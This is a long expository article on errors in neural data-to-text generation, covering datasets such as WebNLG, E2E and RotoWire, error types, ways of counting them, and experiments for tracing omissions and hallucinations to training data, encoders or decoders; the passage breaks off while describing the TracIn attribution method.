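# Tracing errors in neural data-to-text generation to their causes inside the model

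## What does a data-to-text generator do, and what does it get wrong?

Data-to-text generators write prose that states the content of structured data. They may turn a table of temperatures into a forecast, the statistics of a basketball game into a match report, or a few database facts about a person into a short biography. Researchers have built such systems for decades, intended for uses such as journalism, financial reporting and medicine. Good output reads well and agrees with the data, and researchers call this agreement faithfulness. Neural networks, which took over the field in the second half of the 2010s, made fluency easy, but faithfulness remains difficult. Neural generators leave facts out, get them wrong, invent them, or repeat themselves.

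### Three kinds of input

Input of any form consists of records, each one a unit of data, such as a table cell with its labels. Three datasets from 2017 cover the main forms, and much of the research on errors still relies on them.

The records in WebNLG are RDF triples, which are facts in the form subject, property, object. *The WebNLG Challenge* (Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues, 2017) pairs sets of one to seven triples from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, with texts that people wrote to express them. One set gives John E Blaha's birth date, birthplace (San Antonio) and occupation (fighter pilot). The matching text fits all three facts into one sentence, names Blaha once, and turns the property "occupation" into "worked as".

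The E2E dataset describes restaurants through lists of attributes and values. *The E2E Dataset* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2017) gives the example of Loch Fyne, listed with the type "restaurant", French food, a price range below £20 and "yes" for family-friendliness. One crowd worker wrote the price as "a budget of below £20", and another as "perfect on the wallet". Workers could skip values they thought unimportant, and in a sample of 50 pairs, 40% of the texts omitted or added something.

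RotoWire is much larger. *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation* (Wiseman, Shieber and Rush, 2017) built it by matching professional summaries of basketball games with the full statistics of each game. Each record has a type, an entity and a value, such as POINTS, Russell Westbrook, 50. Each game has 628 records, and the journalist mentions only a small selection of them.

| Dataset | Records per input | Average text | Data–text pairs | What the text should mention |
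|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 1–7 triples | 23 words | 25,298 | every triple |
| E2E | 3–8 attributes | 20 words | 50,602 | whatever the writer found useful |
| RotoWire | 628 table records | 337 words | about 4,900 | a selection |

The last column affects what counts as an error. Omitting a triple from a WebNLG text is clearly an error, but a basketball report leaves out most of the data by design, so someone has to judge whether a particular omission matters.

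### From pipelines to prompts

Older systems split the job into stages. Gatt and Krahmer (2017), in *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation*, list the classic ones: choose the information, order it, find words for it, decide how to refer to each person or thing, and combine everything into grammatical sentences. Their running example, a system that reports on a patient's heart rate, picks out the episodes of low heart rate, orders them, plans the sentences, and then produces English. A developer can read the result that each stage passes to the next.

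The simplest data-to-text generator is a template with gaps for the data. Wiseman and colleagues wrote one for basketball that produces a sentence about the two teams, six sentences giving the points and rebounds of the six highest scorers, and a stock ending about the next game. The result doesn't read like journalism, but nearly every statistic in it is right.

The 2017 WebNLG competition tested pipelines and neural systems on the same data. On topics that the training data covered, a neural system from the ADAPT Centre in Dublin came first with 60.6 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with human reference texts. FORGe, a pipeline whose developers wrote templates for each property by hand, scored 40.9. On new topics, FORGe led with 35.7 and the ADAPT system dropped to 10.5. FORGe's developers could add templates for unfamiliar properties, while the neural system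 had only what it had learned in training.

Neural systems of that generation have two parts, an encoder that turns the input into vectors (lists of numbers) and a decoder that writes the text from them word by word. In Wiseman and colleagues' model, the encoder looks up learned vectors for a record's type, entity and value, and a small network merges them into a single vector of 600 numbers, $\tilde r_j$ for record number $j$. The decoder carries a running state $h_t$, also 600 numbers, which sums up the text so far at step $t$. Before each word, a mechanism called attention weighs the records against that state:

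$$\alpha_{t,j}=\frac{\exp(h_t^\top \tilde r_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{J}\exp(h_t^\top \tilde r_k)},\qquad c_t=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\alpha_{t,j}\,\tilde r_j$$

The product $h_t^\top \tilde r_j$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they point in similar directions. Taking the exponential of each product and dividing by the sum of the exponentials over all $J$ records (indexed by $k$) gives positive weights $\alpha_{t,j}$ that add up to 1. The context vector $c_t$ is the average of the record vectors, weighted by $\alpha_{t,j}$. The decoder uses $c_t$ and $h_t$ to compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary.

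Names and numbers are a problem for this design, because many of them hardly occur in training. Wiseman and colleagues therefore let the decoder copy values straight from the input. The probability of the next word becomes a mixture:

$$p(y_t\mid y_{<t},s)=g_t\,p_{\text{gen}}(y_t\mid y_{<t},s)+(1-g_t)\,p_{\text{copy}}(y_t\mid y_{<t},s)$$

Here $y_t$ is the word at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ are the words before it, and $s$ is the set of records. $p_{\text{gen}}$ is the word's probability when the decoder generates from its vocabulary, and $p_{\text{copy}}$ is its probability when the decoder copies, summed over all records that have this word as their value. The copy switch $g_t$ is the probability of generating rather than copying, which a small network computes at each step. If $g_t$ is 0.1 and the copying part assigns a total probability of 0.8 to records with the value 50, copying contributes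 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the probability of "50".

Training adjusts all the parts at once to raise the probability of each word the human writer used, given the data and the writer's earlier words. The training objective has no term for whether a statement is true.

The next generation of models, such as BART and T5, also have an encoder and a decoder. They are transformers, which apply attention in every layer, along with learned transformations of the vectors. Their developers first trained them on large amounts of ordinary text. Researchers then fine-tune them by continuing the training on data-to-text pairs, with the triples written one after another as a string.

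Most recent work skips fine-tuning. The user pastes the data into a large language model's prompt, in a common format such as JSON or CSV, and adds an instruction. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) describes performance with this approach as strong, without task-specific training or large collections of human-written references. Most such models have no separate encoder, so the data, the instruction and the text generated so far form one sequence, and the model can attend to all of it. How the data is prepared still matters. When Kasner and Dušek (2024) left out the units in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, the models guessed them, which is harmless for a temperature in Celsius but not for a wind speed that could be in km/h or m/s.

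### The kinds of error

*How (Not) to Find Errors in LLM Outputs* (Dušek, 2026) reprints one input from the 2018 E2E competition with the outputs of five systems, which illustrate three types of error. The input gives the name Cotto, the type "coffee shop", and a location near The Bakers. Two systems got everything right. One called Cotto only "a place" near The Bakers, which is an omission, a fact in the input that the text should state but does not. Another added "a low price range", which is a hallucination, a statement that the input does not support. The fifth called Cotto a pub, which is a contradiction, a statement that conflicts with the input.

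Generated texts can also contradict themselves. Wiseman and colleagues print a report by their best model that opens with the Utah Jazz beating the Houston Rockets 117–91 in Salt Lake City. A few sentences later, the Rockets "secure the victory in front of their home crowd", a contradiction that readers can spot without checking the statistics. In between, the Rockets out-rebound "the Rockets", 49–49, and both teams have the same win-loss record. The report also contains mild repetition, which is the needless reuse of a word, phrase or fact. It mentions the "quick start" of the opening quarter in two consecutive sentences.

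The fifth type, distortion, concerns an input entity that the text does mention, but partly wrongly. Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2024), in *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models*, give an example that contains omission as well. They fine-tuned BART on WebNLG and gave it these five triples:

- Nurhan Atasoy, award, State Award for Superior Achievement
- Istanbul, metropolitan population density, 2691.0
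- Nurhan Atasoy, residence, Turkey
- Nurhan Atasoy, birthplace, Reşadiye
- Nurhan Atasoy, residence, Istanbul

The triples contain six distinct entities: Atasoy, the award, Istanbul, the number 2691.0, Turkey and Reşadiye. BART's first sentence was "Reşadiye born and Istanbul based, Guran Ataturk, won the State Award for Superior_Excellence." Its second sentence gave the population density correctly, so Istanbul, Reşadiye and the number came through intact. The output has one omission, Turkey, and two distortions: "Nurhan Atasoy" became "Guran Ataturk" and "Achievement" became "Excellence". The output is fluent, and someone without the input would have no reason to doubt the name.

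These types are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. A distorted name also conflicts with the input, so distortion overlaps with contradiction. Thomson and Reiter (2020) give a harder case in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*. Suppose Lou Williams had 14 points and 1 rebound, Solomon Hill had 30 points and 6 rebounds, and the text credits Williams with 30 points and 6 rebounds. Either both numbers are wrong or the name is. Thomson and Reiter told their annotators to choose the reading with the fewest mistakes, which here means marking the name as wrong. That rule is sensible for counting errors, but it doesn't establish whether the model picked the wrong player or the wrong figures, which a search for causes would have to find out.

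They also depart from the definition of hallucination given above. If a system with no data about future games writes that the Suns will next play away against the Boston Celtics, the input does not support the statement. Thomson and Reiter still do not count it as an error if it happens to be true, reasoning that users care about what is true. For diagnosis, it is better to check statements against the input, because the same model behaviour produces the guess whether or not it turns out to be true.

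### How researchers count errors

The most careful method is span annotation, in which people mark the exact words that are wrong and assign each error a category. Thomson and Reiter had three annotators check every story, using any sources they liked, and kept the errors that a majority agreed on. Annotating a 300-word story cost about $30 in fees and took half an hour of a researcher's time. Of 18 crowd workers who tried the qualifying task, ten made no effort and three became annotators.

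For a restaurant text with at most eight attributes, a simple script can check whether the right value appears for each one. Longer texts need a more flexible method, so Wiseman and colleagues trained a second model to extract facts from the generated report and compared these with the table. Of the facts it extracted from their best neural system's reports, 72% matched the data, against 99% for the template. The neural system still had the higher BLEU score, 14.5 against 6.8, because its text sounded more like a journalist's. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) reports the same mismatch in models that fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. It concludes that adapting a model to the task can bring its output closer to the references without necessarily reducing factual errors.

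Automatic checks also make mistakes. In the Atasoy example, the program that Faille and colleagues used to find missing entities flagged Turkey and Atasoy but not the garbled award. The program also cannot distinguish omissions from distortions. Compared with their manual labels for omissions, about half of its flags were correct (precision 0.52), and it found about two thirds of the labelled omissions (recall 0.66).

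Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to find errors. Kasner and Dušek instructed GPT-4 to list the errors in each text, giving the exact words, a reason and one of four categories for each: incorrect (contradicting the data), not checkable (roughly, a hallucination), misleading, and other, which included repetition. Crowd workers marked the same texts. People and GPT-4 each flagged about 21% of the words, but they agreed on only 6%. They agreed more on how many errors a text had, and more still on which domains were worst. Pairs of human annotators showed the same pattern.

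In later comparisons, models look better as annotators, though perhaps only because the humans look worse. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) compared language models with experts and skilled crowd workers at marking error spans. According to Dušek's account of this line of work, models now agree with people on data-to-text output better than people agree with each other on average. The models tend to mark minor problems, and only about half of the spans they mark are correct, but the same is true of the spans that humans mark. Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), who ran a shared task on English and Spanish, found that models and humans usually rank systems alike, though models give higher scores. A ranking of systems on one test is therefore fairly safe to use, but an absolute error rate depends a good deal on which people or models marked the errors.

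Most of these counts cover only what the text contains, so a generator that wrote very little would do well on them. Detecting omissions requires a separate check.

### How the rates have moved

Thomson and Reiter applied their method to 21 basketball stories, seven from each of three neural systems published between 2017 and 2020. They found 418 errors, about 20 per story. The stories averaged 289 words, so there was one error every 14 or 15 words. Of the errors, 184 were wrong numbers, 105 were wrong names and 80 were other wrong words. Only 19 were context errors, where a phrase misleads because of what surrounds it. For example, a sentence about Isaiah Thomas of the Suns that follows one about Marc Gasol of the Grizzlies can make them seem to be teammates.

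Prompted models did better on short inputs but still made errors. Axelsson and Skantze (2023), in *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, found that ChatGPT inserted unsupported information at a rate of around 10–15%, a higher rate than most of the stronger purpose-built systems before it.

Kasner and Dušek then tested three open models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr, on freshly collected data to ensure the models had not seen it in training. The data covered five domains: weather, phone specifications, ice hockey, health statistics and general facts. The models made at least one error in 76–86% of outputs according to human annotators, and in 89–94% according to GPT-4. The corresponding figures for GPT-3.5, a larger commercial model, were 61% and 76%. The type of error varied with the input. The models seldom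 contradicted the short lists of general facts but often added to them, with about one statement per text that could not be checked against the data. Weather forecasts, which were generated from long tables of readings, averaged more than eight errors each.

Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, returned to the same five domains with newer models. Their figures are errors per output, with GPT-5.1 as the judge and no task-specific training for the generators:

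| Model | General facts | Ice hockey | Weather | Phones | Health statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.76 | 1.05 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 0.45 | 0.63 | 2.53 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.27 | 0.59 | 3.37 | 1.17 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.74 | 1.38 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 2.11 |

The 8-billion-parameter model makes about 1.3 errors per text, averaged over the domains. GPT-4 counted between 3.6 and 4.1 per text for the three 7-billion-parameter models that Kasner and Dušek tested. The counts aren't exactly comparable because the judge changed, but that change is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Models of this size very probably make fewer errors than they did two years earlier.

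 Models of this size very probably do make fewer errors than they did two years earlier.

Model size affects errors most when the input is long. The smallest Qwen3 model makes eight times as many errors as GPT-4.1 on weather, but hardly any more on phones. Fine-tuning on WebNLG helped the 32-billion-parameter model in four of the five domains, but it raised the smallest model's errors to almost 17 per weather forecast, perhaps because training on short sets of triples does not prepare a model well for long tables. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and is no longer a leading model, so the best current systems probably make fewer errors than the top row shows.

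*When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a response misquotes a table value or leaves out one it needs. On ToTTo, a dataset of Wikipedia tables with one-sentence descriptions, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters made such errors in about 18% of responses. That figure includes errors in the reasoning the model writes before its answer, so the share of faulty descriptions may be lower. On questions about tables, the rates ranged from 6% for gpt-oss-20b to 46% for Llama 4 Scout, and explicitly telling the models not to misquote or omit anything barely helped.

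Large open-weight models now rarely make errors on small inputs. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave such models inputs of one to nine triples and found each type of error in at most 1.3% of the outputs. Accuracy is still harder to achieve with small models, low-resource languages and larger inputs.

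## Why is it hard to say which part of the model caused an error?

An error count shows how often a generator fails, but not what to change. When BART left Turkey out of its text about Nurhan Atasoy, the cause could have been the examples it learned from, the vectors its encoder produced, the way its decoder builds sentences, or several of these. *The Natural Language Generation Pipeline, Neural Text Generation and Explainability* (Faille, Gatt and Gardent, 2020) describes end-to-end models as black boxes whose errors are difficult to understand and solve. *Text Generation* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026), a review of 257 papers that excludes data-to-text, still lists hallucination and interpretability among nine open challenges.

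Diagnosing an error can mean four things. Detecting it means noticing that Turkey is missing, which requires only the triples and the text. Locating it means finding a part of the system where a change would have made Turkey appear. Explaining it means working out how that part came to behave this way, perhaps because training texts seldom name the country after a well-known city. Repairing it means changing the system so that Turkey appears and other texts don't get worse. An error can be repaired without being located or explained, as when a program checks every text and regenerates the faulty ones. In *Data-Based Natural Language Generation*, Faille (2023) assigns detecting and counting errors to evaluation, and analysing them to explainability research. Most of the difficulty is in locating and explaining errors, and the usual argument that this is hard combines several claims, some stronger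 than others.

### The text does not show how the error arose

Van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021), in *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, define errors as countable things that went wrong, as identified from the generated text. This lets researchers compare a rule-based pipeline with a neural model on equal terms, but the error categories carry no information about how the system produced the errors. They advise caution with the words "omission" and "hallucination" because these suggest something the system did, and nobody can reliably tell from the output alone how an error came about. The words are fine if they only describe a mismatch between input and text.

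Van Miltenburg and colleagues distinguish data problems from system problems, in which a component malfunctions. In their example of a data problem, a player scores three goals in a match but the data records only one, so even a perfect generator will falsely report one goal. A reader who has only the report cannot tell which kind of problem caused the error, but someone who also has the data and an independent record of the match can. This shows only that diagnosis needs more than the text.

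Researchers have often lacked even counts of the errors their systems make. Van Miltenburg and colleagues examined 71 papers from three conferences between 2010 and 2020 that each presented a text-generating system, and found five that analysed the system's errors systematically.

The labels are also noisy. Faille and colleagues set no formal threshold between omissions and distortions, leaving the decision to their annotators. In one input, NASA selected Alan Shepard in 1959. BART generated two texts in which he graduated in 1957 and joined NASA "the same year". One annotator marked 1959 as mentioned, and another marked it as distorted. On a sample of 100 texts, agreement between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.56 to 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their automatic detector was even noisier.

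Random noise of this sort mostly hides real differences inside the model. Noise that varies with the condition under study is worse, because it can create a difference that isn't there. Kochelka and colleagues found that using a poorly chosen language model as the judge would have exaggerated how much worse generators do on input that contradicts what they learned in training.

### No single step decides whether to state a fact

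A classic pipeline produces a list of the facts to state, so if Turkey is missing from the output, a developer can check whether it was on the list. An end-to-end model produces no such list, and according to *Recent Advances in Neural Text Generation* (2022), its implicit numerical features make generation harder to analyse and control. Omissions are the hardest errors to trace. A hallucination such as "a low price range" begins at a particular word, and a researcher can examine that word's probability, but the missing Turkey has no position in the text because the decoder wrote something else at every step.

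This is true of the design, but training could produce an internal value that works like a decision to mention an entity, and researchers can look for one. Models with a copy switch are a partial exception even in their design, since the switch gives a readable number at each word. However, that number indicates where the word comes from, not whether a fact gets stated.

### Everything can influence everything

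A neural generator computes the probability of a text $y$ given an input $x$ as a product over its $T$ words:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's learned weights. Every factor can depend on all the weights, the whole input and all the earlier words. Even the order of the triples matters, although it carries no meaning. Faille and colleagues gave BART 22,657 sets of triples, most of them in several orders, making 93,488 inputs. BART produced 71,644 different texts.

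Because the decoder takes its own earlier words as input, one error can lead to others. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) presents three sets of questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then justified with a false claim. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 87%. In those cases, the models gave a wrong answer first and then wrote claims that fitted it, so the cause was probably not a lack of knowledge.

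A basketball report that names the wrong winner in its first sentence could go wrong in the same way. A researcher who examined only a later error would then look for the cause in the wrong place. One remedy is to correct the first wrong word, let the model continue from there, and see whether the later errors disappear.

Still, a word may depend on some parts of the model more than others. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled individual layers of language models and found that this typically affected only a small number of later layers. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right answer. If the causes of data-to-text errors are similarly concentrated, researchers have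 a fair chance of finding them.

### Causes can duplicate or hide one another

The standard causal test is to change something inside the model and see whether the error goes away. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that this test misses causes when each of several is enough to produce the error on its own. Suppose the encoder's signal for Turkey is too weak for the decoder to use, and the decoder would also have skipped any country after "Istanbul based". Fixing only one of these problems still leaves Turkey out of the text, so the test reveals the causes only if both are fixed together.

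The first cause in a chain also doesn't always affect the final outcome. Mueller uses an example from philosophy in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a change in the encoder can alter the decoder's state, and that state can determine a word, even if the change in the encoder doesn't affect the word. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect on the text itself.

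Mueller expects such chains to be more reliable where all the information has to pass through a bottleneck. In BART, the encoder's complete output is a bottleneck because the decoder can access the triples only through it. A prompted model without a separate encoder has no comparable boundary between processing the data and writing the text.

Disabling a component can also make it seem less important than it is, because other components make up for the loss. McGrath and colleagues disabled one attention layer and saw another compensate, which they named the Hydra effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports compensation in many later layers of different models and describes it as imperfect and noisy.

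Ahmad and colleagues argue that nothing switches on when a component fails. In their account, the compensating components were already pushing against it, in proportion to its signal:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

$E_r$ is what component $r$ contributes to the right answer. $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal from the component under study, where 1 is normal, 0 is removed and −1 is reversed. $\text{own}_r$ is the part of the contribution that does not depend on this signal, and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope, which is negative for a counterweight.

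Suppose a component adds 5 points to the right answer, and a counterweight with $\text{own}_r=0$ and $\gamma_r=-2$ subtracts 2, for a net score of 3. Removing the component also stops the counterweight from subtracting, so the score falls from 3 to 0. The component therefore seems to have contributed 3 points, although it directly contributed 5.

Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. If this account is right, researchers can predict compensation well enough to correct for it. But the evidence comes mainly from true-or-false questions and may not apply to a model that writes a page from a table.

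### Five candidate causes and how to separate them

It is still possible to find out why Turkey is missing. The five main candidate causes are noisy training data, a weak encoding, the decoder's learned language patterns, the decoding strategy, and parametric knowledge (information retained from training). Testing each one requires an experiment that changes one factor and keeps the others as fixed as possible.

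To test whether the training data caused the error, a researcher would collect the examples whose data list both a city and a country as someone's residence. Writers may have left the country out of the text because readers know where the city is. The researcher would add it wherever it is missing and retrain the model. A control model would be trained with the same number of edits to unrelated examples. If Turkey appears only in the text from the model trained on the completed examples, the incomplete examples caused the omission. Training runs differ by chance, so each version needs several runs.

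Faille and colleagues tried to limit errors caused by noisy training data by choosing WebNLG, whose human-written texts should contain less noise than automatically collected ones. However, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that the training objectives would lead to errors even if the training data had none.

To test whether a weak encoding caused the omission, the researcher can keep BART's decoder unchanged and replace the encoder's vectors for the Turkey triple with vectors from another input whose text does mention Turkey. If Turkey now appears, the encoding may be at fault. But the borrowed vectors might be strong enough to override a fault elsewhere, so the researcher should also do the reverse and put Atasoy's vectors into the other input. If that input's text then omits Turkey, the evidence that the encoding is at fault is much stronger. Gardent (2023), in the abstract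 of a lecture on this work, writes that omissions "can be tracked back to the encoder". Showing that the encoder causes omissions would take an intervention like this one, and Faille and colleagues name interventions on the encoder's vectors as an important next step.

To test the decoder's language habits, the researcher does the opposite, keeping the encoder's output fixed and changing the preceding text. The researcher could make the text begin "Nurhan Atasoy lives in Istanbul," and measure the probability that "Turkey" comes next. A high probability would suggest that the information was available and that BART's compressed opening, "Reşadiye born and Istanbul based", gave it no place in the sentence. But "Turkey" often follows "Istanbul," in ordinary writing, so the decoder might produce it without using the data. The researcher therefore has to repeat the test on an input without the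 Turkey triple and rely only on the difference between the two probabilities.

The decoding strategy is the easiest part to check. The researcher writes a version of the text of about the same length that includes Turkey, since each extra word usually lowers the total probability. The model then computes the probability of both versions. If the one with Turkey is more probable, the strategy missed a more probable text. If it is less probable, a better search for the most probable text would not have helped. Faille and colleagues found that four strategies left out largely the same entities, so the decoding strategy is probably not the main cause of omissions in BART.

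The remaining possible cause is parametric knowledge. BART may have learned before fine-tuning that Istanbul is in Turkey, which would make naming the country redundant. Changing Turkey to Norway in the triple would test this, because the country would no longer follow from the city. If BART reliably mentions Norway but not Turkey, remembered geography is a likely reason. A new name also changes the encoding, so the researcher needs many such swaps, with names of similar length and frequency. The garbled name in the same sentence, "Guran Ataturk", also looks like it came from memory, since Atatürk is a far more famous Turkish name than Atasoy, but this is a guess until someone tries the same triples with other names.

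More than one of these tests could come out positive, because some of the candidate causes can be true at once. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes several kinds of hallucination, including snowballing and the repetition of false training data, to associations between word sequences that the model learned in training. If BART learned from its training texts to stop after the city, the decoder is producing an error that originated in the data. Someone repairing the model could then change either the data or the decoder.

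### What a comparison of architectures can show

It takes less work to compare the errors of models with different designs. *How Do Seq2Seq Models Perform on End-to-End Data-to-Text Generation?* (Yin and Wan, 2022) does this for five models on E2E, WebNLG, ToTTo and WikiBio. WikiBio pairs Wikipedia fact boxes with the first sentence of a biography. Annotators marked eight types of error in 1,600 texts, 80 for each model on each dataset, with two annotators per text.

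An error's penalty is its length in words multiplied by 1, 3 or 7, depending on its severity. An omission counts as one word. The table gives the penalty per 100 words for the four most common error types, averaged over the datasets. "Misused facts" covers distorted names and facts attached to the wrong thing. For example, a model called Georgetown the largest city in its county, when it is only the county seat. "Needless facts" are irrelevant details from the input.

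| Model | Omissions | Misused facts | Hallucinations | Needless facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer without pre-training | 10.4 | 9.3 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| The same with a copy mechanism | 6.2 | 6.6 | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| T5-small | 5.9 | 4.6 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| T5-base | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| BART-base | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The first two rows give the most informative comparison, since they differ mainly in the copy mechanism. The mechanism reduced three types of error and more than doubled the fourth. Yin and Wan suggest that the decoder tends to copy long stretches of the input and has trouble stopping. They also suggest that models omit facts because long inputs are hard to encode. They offer both only as likely reasons, and the comparison tests neither. Someone could test the first by checking whether the copy switch stays on through the needless words, and the second by lengthening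 the input without changing the facts that the text should state.

The results also depend on the dataset, which the averages do not show. On ToTTo, BART-base had an omission score of 2.7, against 19.7 for the Transformer without pre-training. On WikiBio, it did slightly worse than that Transformer, with 9.6 against 8.8. WikiBio has noisy target texts and does not indicate which facts to include, so part of the problem may be in the data. But the datasets also differ in size, topic and length, and the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of these differences.

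Comparisons like this can show that a design choice changes the rate of an error if little else differs. T5-base and BART-base differ in both size and pre-training, so either or both could explain the gap between them. Adding a copy mechanism and retraining changes weights throughout the model, so a lower error rate afterwards does not show that the lack of a copy mechanism caused the original errors. A difference in averages also only suggests where to look for the reason that one particular text omits Turkey.

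### Two replies

One reply is that pipelines don't solve the problem, because they pass errors from one module to the next. Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Neural data-to-text generation*, built a neural pipeline for WebNLG with most of the classic stages, starting with a module that orders the triples. One of their inputs lists two clubs for Massimo Drago and a third that he manages. If the ordering module returned the property "club" once instead of twice, the later modules wouldn't receive the second club, and the text would omit it.

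But a developer could see in the first module's output that the club was already missing. Each module can also be scored separately. One version of the ordering module matched a human writer's order for 56% of inputs on familiar topics but only 10% on new ones. Other orders can also be good, so a mismatch isn't necessarily an error, but the drop shows that trouble on new topics begins at the first step. A neural pipeline narrows the search to one module, but it is harder to find out why that module fails, since it is itself an encoder and decoder with no visible steps inside.

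Controlled experiments can often diagnose an end-to-end model without taking it apart, at least when researchers have the weights. They can run the model repeatedly on the same input, replacing one vector at a time. Researchers who can only send inputs can still change one fact at a time, as Kochelka and colleagues did by substituting other entities of the same type. Once designed, most of these experiments take little computation, but testing the training data requires training the model again for every comparison.

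## Do the errors come from the training data?

Training raises the probability of whatever the human writers wrote, including their omissions and additions. If the writers of a restaurant dataset leave out the price in three texts out of ten, a model that fits this data perfectly will give a 30% probability to leaving it out. The decoding strategy affects how often the price is missing from the output. If the omissions are random, a strategy that always takes the likelier option will state the price every time. If writers usually skip the price for coffee shops, the same strategy will skip it for every coffee shop. Noisy reference texts can therefore cause errors, but the output may contain far fewer or far more of them than the data.

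### What cleaning the E2E data changed

In *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) trained the same systems on noisy and cleaned versions of the E2E dataset. One input describes Cotto as a riverside coffee shop near The Portland Arms, with English food, prices below £20 and a low rating. One crowd worker put it in the city centre and left out the price, and another left out the food and the area. A slot is an attribute with its value, and the slot error rate is the number of added, missing and wrong slots divided by the number of slots. The noisy training texts had a slot error rate of 17.7%.

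To clean the data, they kept the texts and changed the inputs. A script used hand-written patterns to find the values each text mentions, then built a new input from them. The text that puts Cotto in the city centre now has an input that gives that area and no price. The script also makes mistakes. Of 200 cleaned pairs they checked by hand, 39 were not fully right.

The table gives slot error rates in percent on the original test set, averaged over five training runs. TGen is an encoder-decoder with attention. Its optional reranker selects the candidate text that a classifier rates closest to the input. SC-LSTM uses learned gates to control which parts of the input it expresses.

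| System | Original data | Fully cleaned | Only omissions cleaned | Only additions cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TGen without reranker | 15.94 | 0.97 | 2.61 | 13.09 |
| TGen with reranker | 4.27 | 0.12 | 0.53 | 3.09 |
| SC-LSTM | 31.51 | 29.37 | – | – |

Cleaning the training data removed 94% of the errors made by TGen without its reranker, a larger reduction than adding the reranker achieved. A manual check of 100 outputs from TGen with the reranker found 22 missing slots after training on the original data and none after training on the cleaned data. Because Dušek and colleagues changed the data and retrained the model, their results are evidence that the original data caused errors rather than merely correlating with them.

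It is less clear which property of the data was responsible. Cleaning also raised the number of distinct inputs from 4,862 to 8,362, and the models may have benefited from the variety. Dušek and colleagues think accuracy matters more, because the gain also appears on a cleaned test set with equally varied inputs. But only the cleaned training data was that varied, so the comparison doesn't rule out that variety helped.

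They also tested whether omissions in the output come specifically from omissions in the data. Correcting only the omissions in the data brought most of the improvement, but they report that it also reduced additions, and they count this against their hypothesis. Additions made up well under 1% of slots in TGen's output, so the experiment could have shown little about them.

SC-LSTM made almost as many errors when trained on the cleaned data as on the original data, so most of its errors probably have another cause. Dušek and colleagues suspect its reliance on placeholders for names and values.

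### Tracing an error to single training examples

A cleaning script is feasible for a dataset with eight restaurant attributes, but few datasets are so regular. Training-data attribution traces an error to the training examples that made it more likely. The direct method is to remove one example, retrain the model, and check whether the error becomes less probable, but this requires a training run for every example.

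Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining. Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on an example $z$, which is low when a model with weights $\theta$ gives its text a high probability. For a training example $z$ and an output $z'$ that needs explaining, the influence is

$$\mathcal I(z,z')=\nabla_\theta L(z',\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$$

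The gradient $\nabla_\theta L(z,\hat\theta)$ contains one number per weight: how fast the loss on $z$ changes as that weight moves away from its trained value in $\hat\theta$. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a training step that makes $z$ more probable usually makes $z'$ more probable too. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how strongly the whole training set holds the weights in place, and its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the other examples put up little resistance. Dividing $\mathcal I$ by the number of training examples gives an estimate of how much the loss on $z'$ would rise if $z$ were absent. (Koh and Liang's own formula has a minus sign, because they measure the effect of giving $z$ more weight.)

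The estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. But the derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which is rarely true of neural networks. The Hessian of a model with 100 million weights also has $10^{16}$ entries, so practical versions have to approximate it.

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, do without the Hessian. Their method, TracIn, follows the training run and adds up how much the loss on $z'$ fell each time the model trained on $z$. In practice it approximates this from $k$ saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

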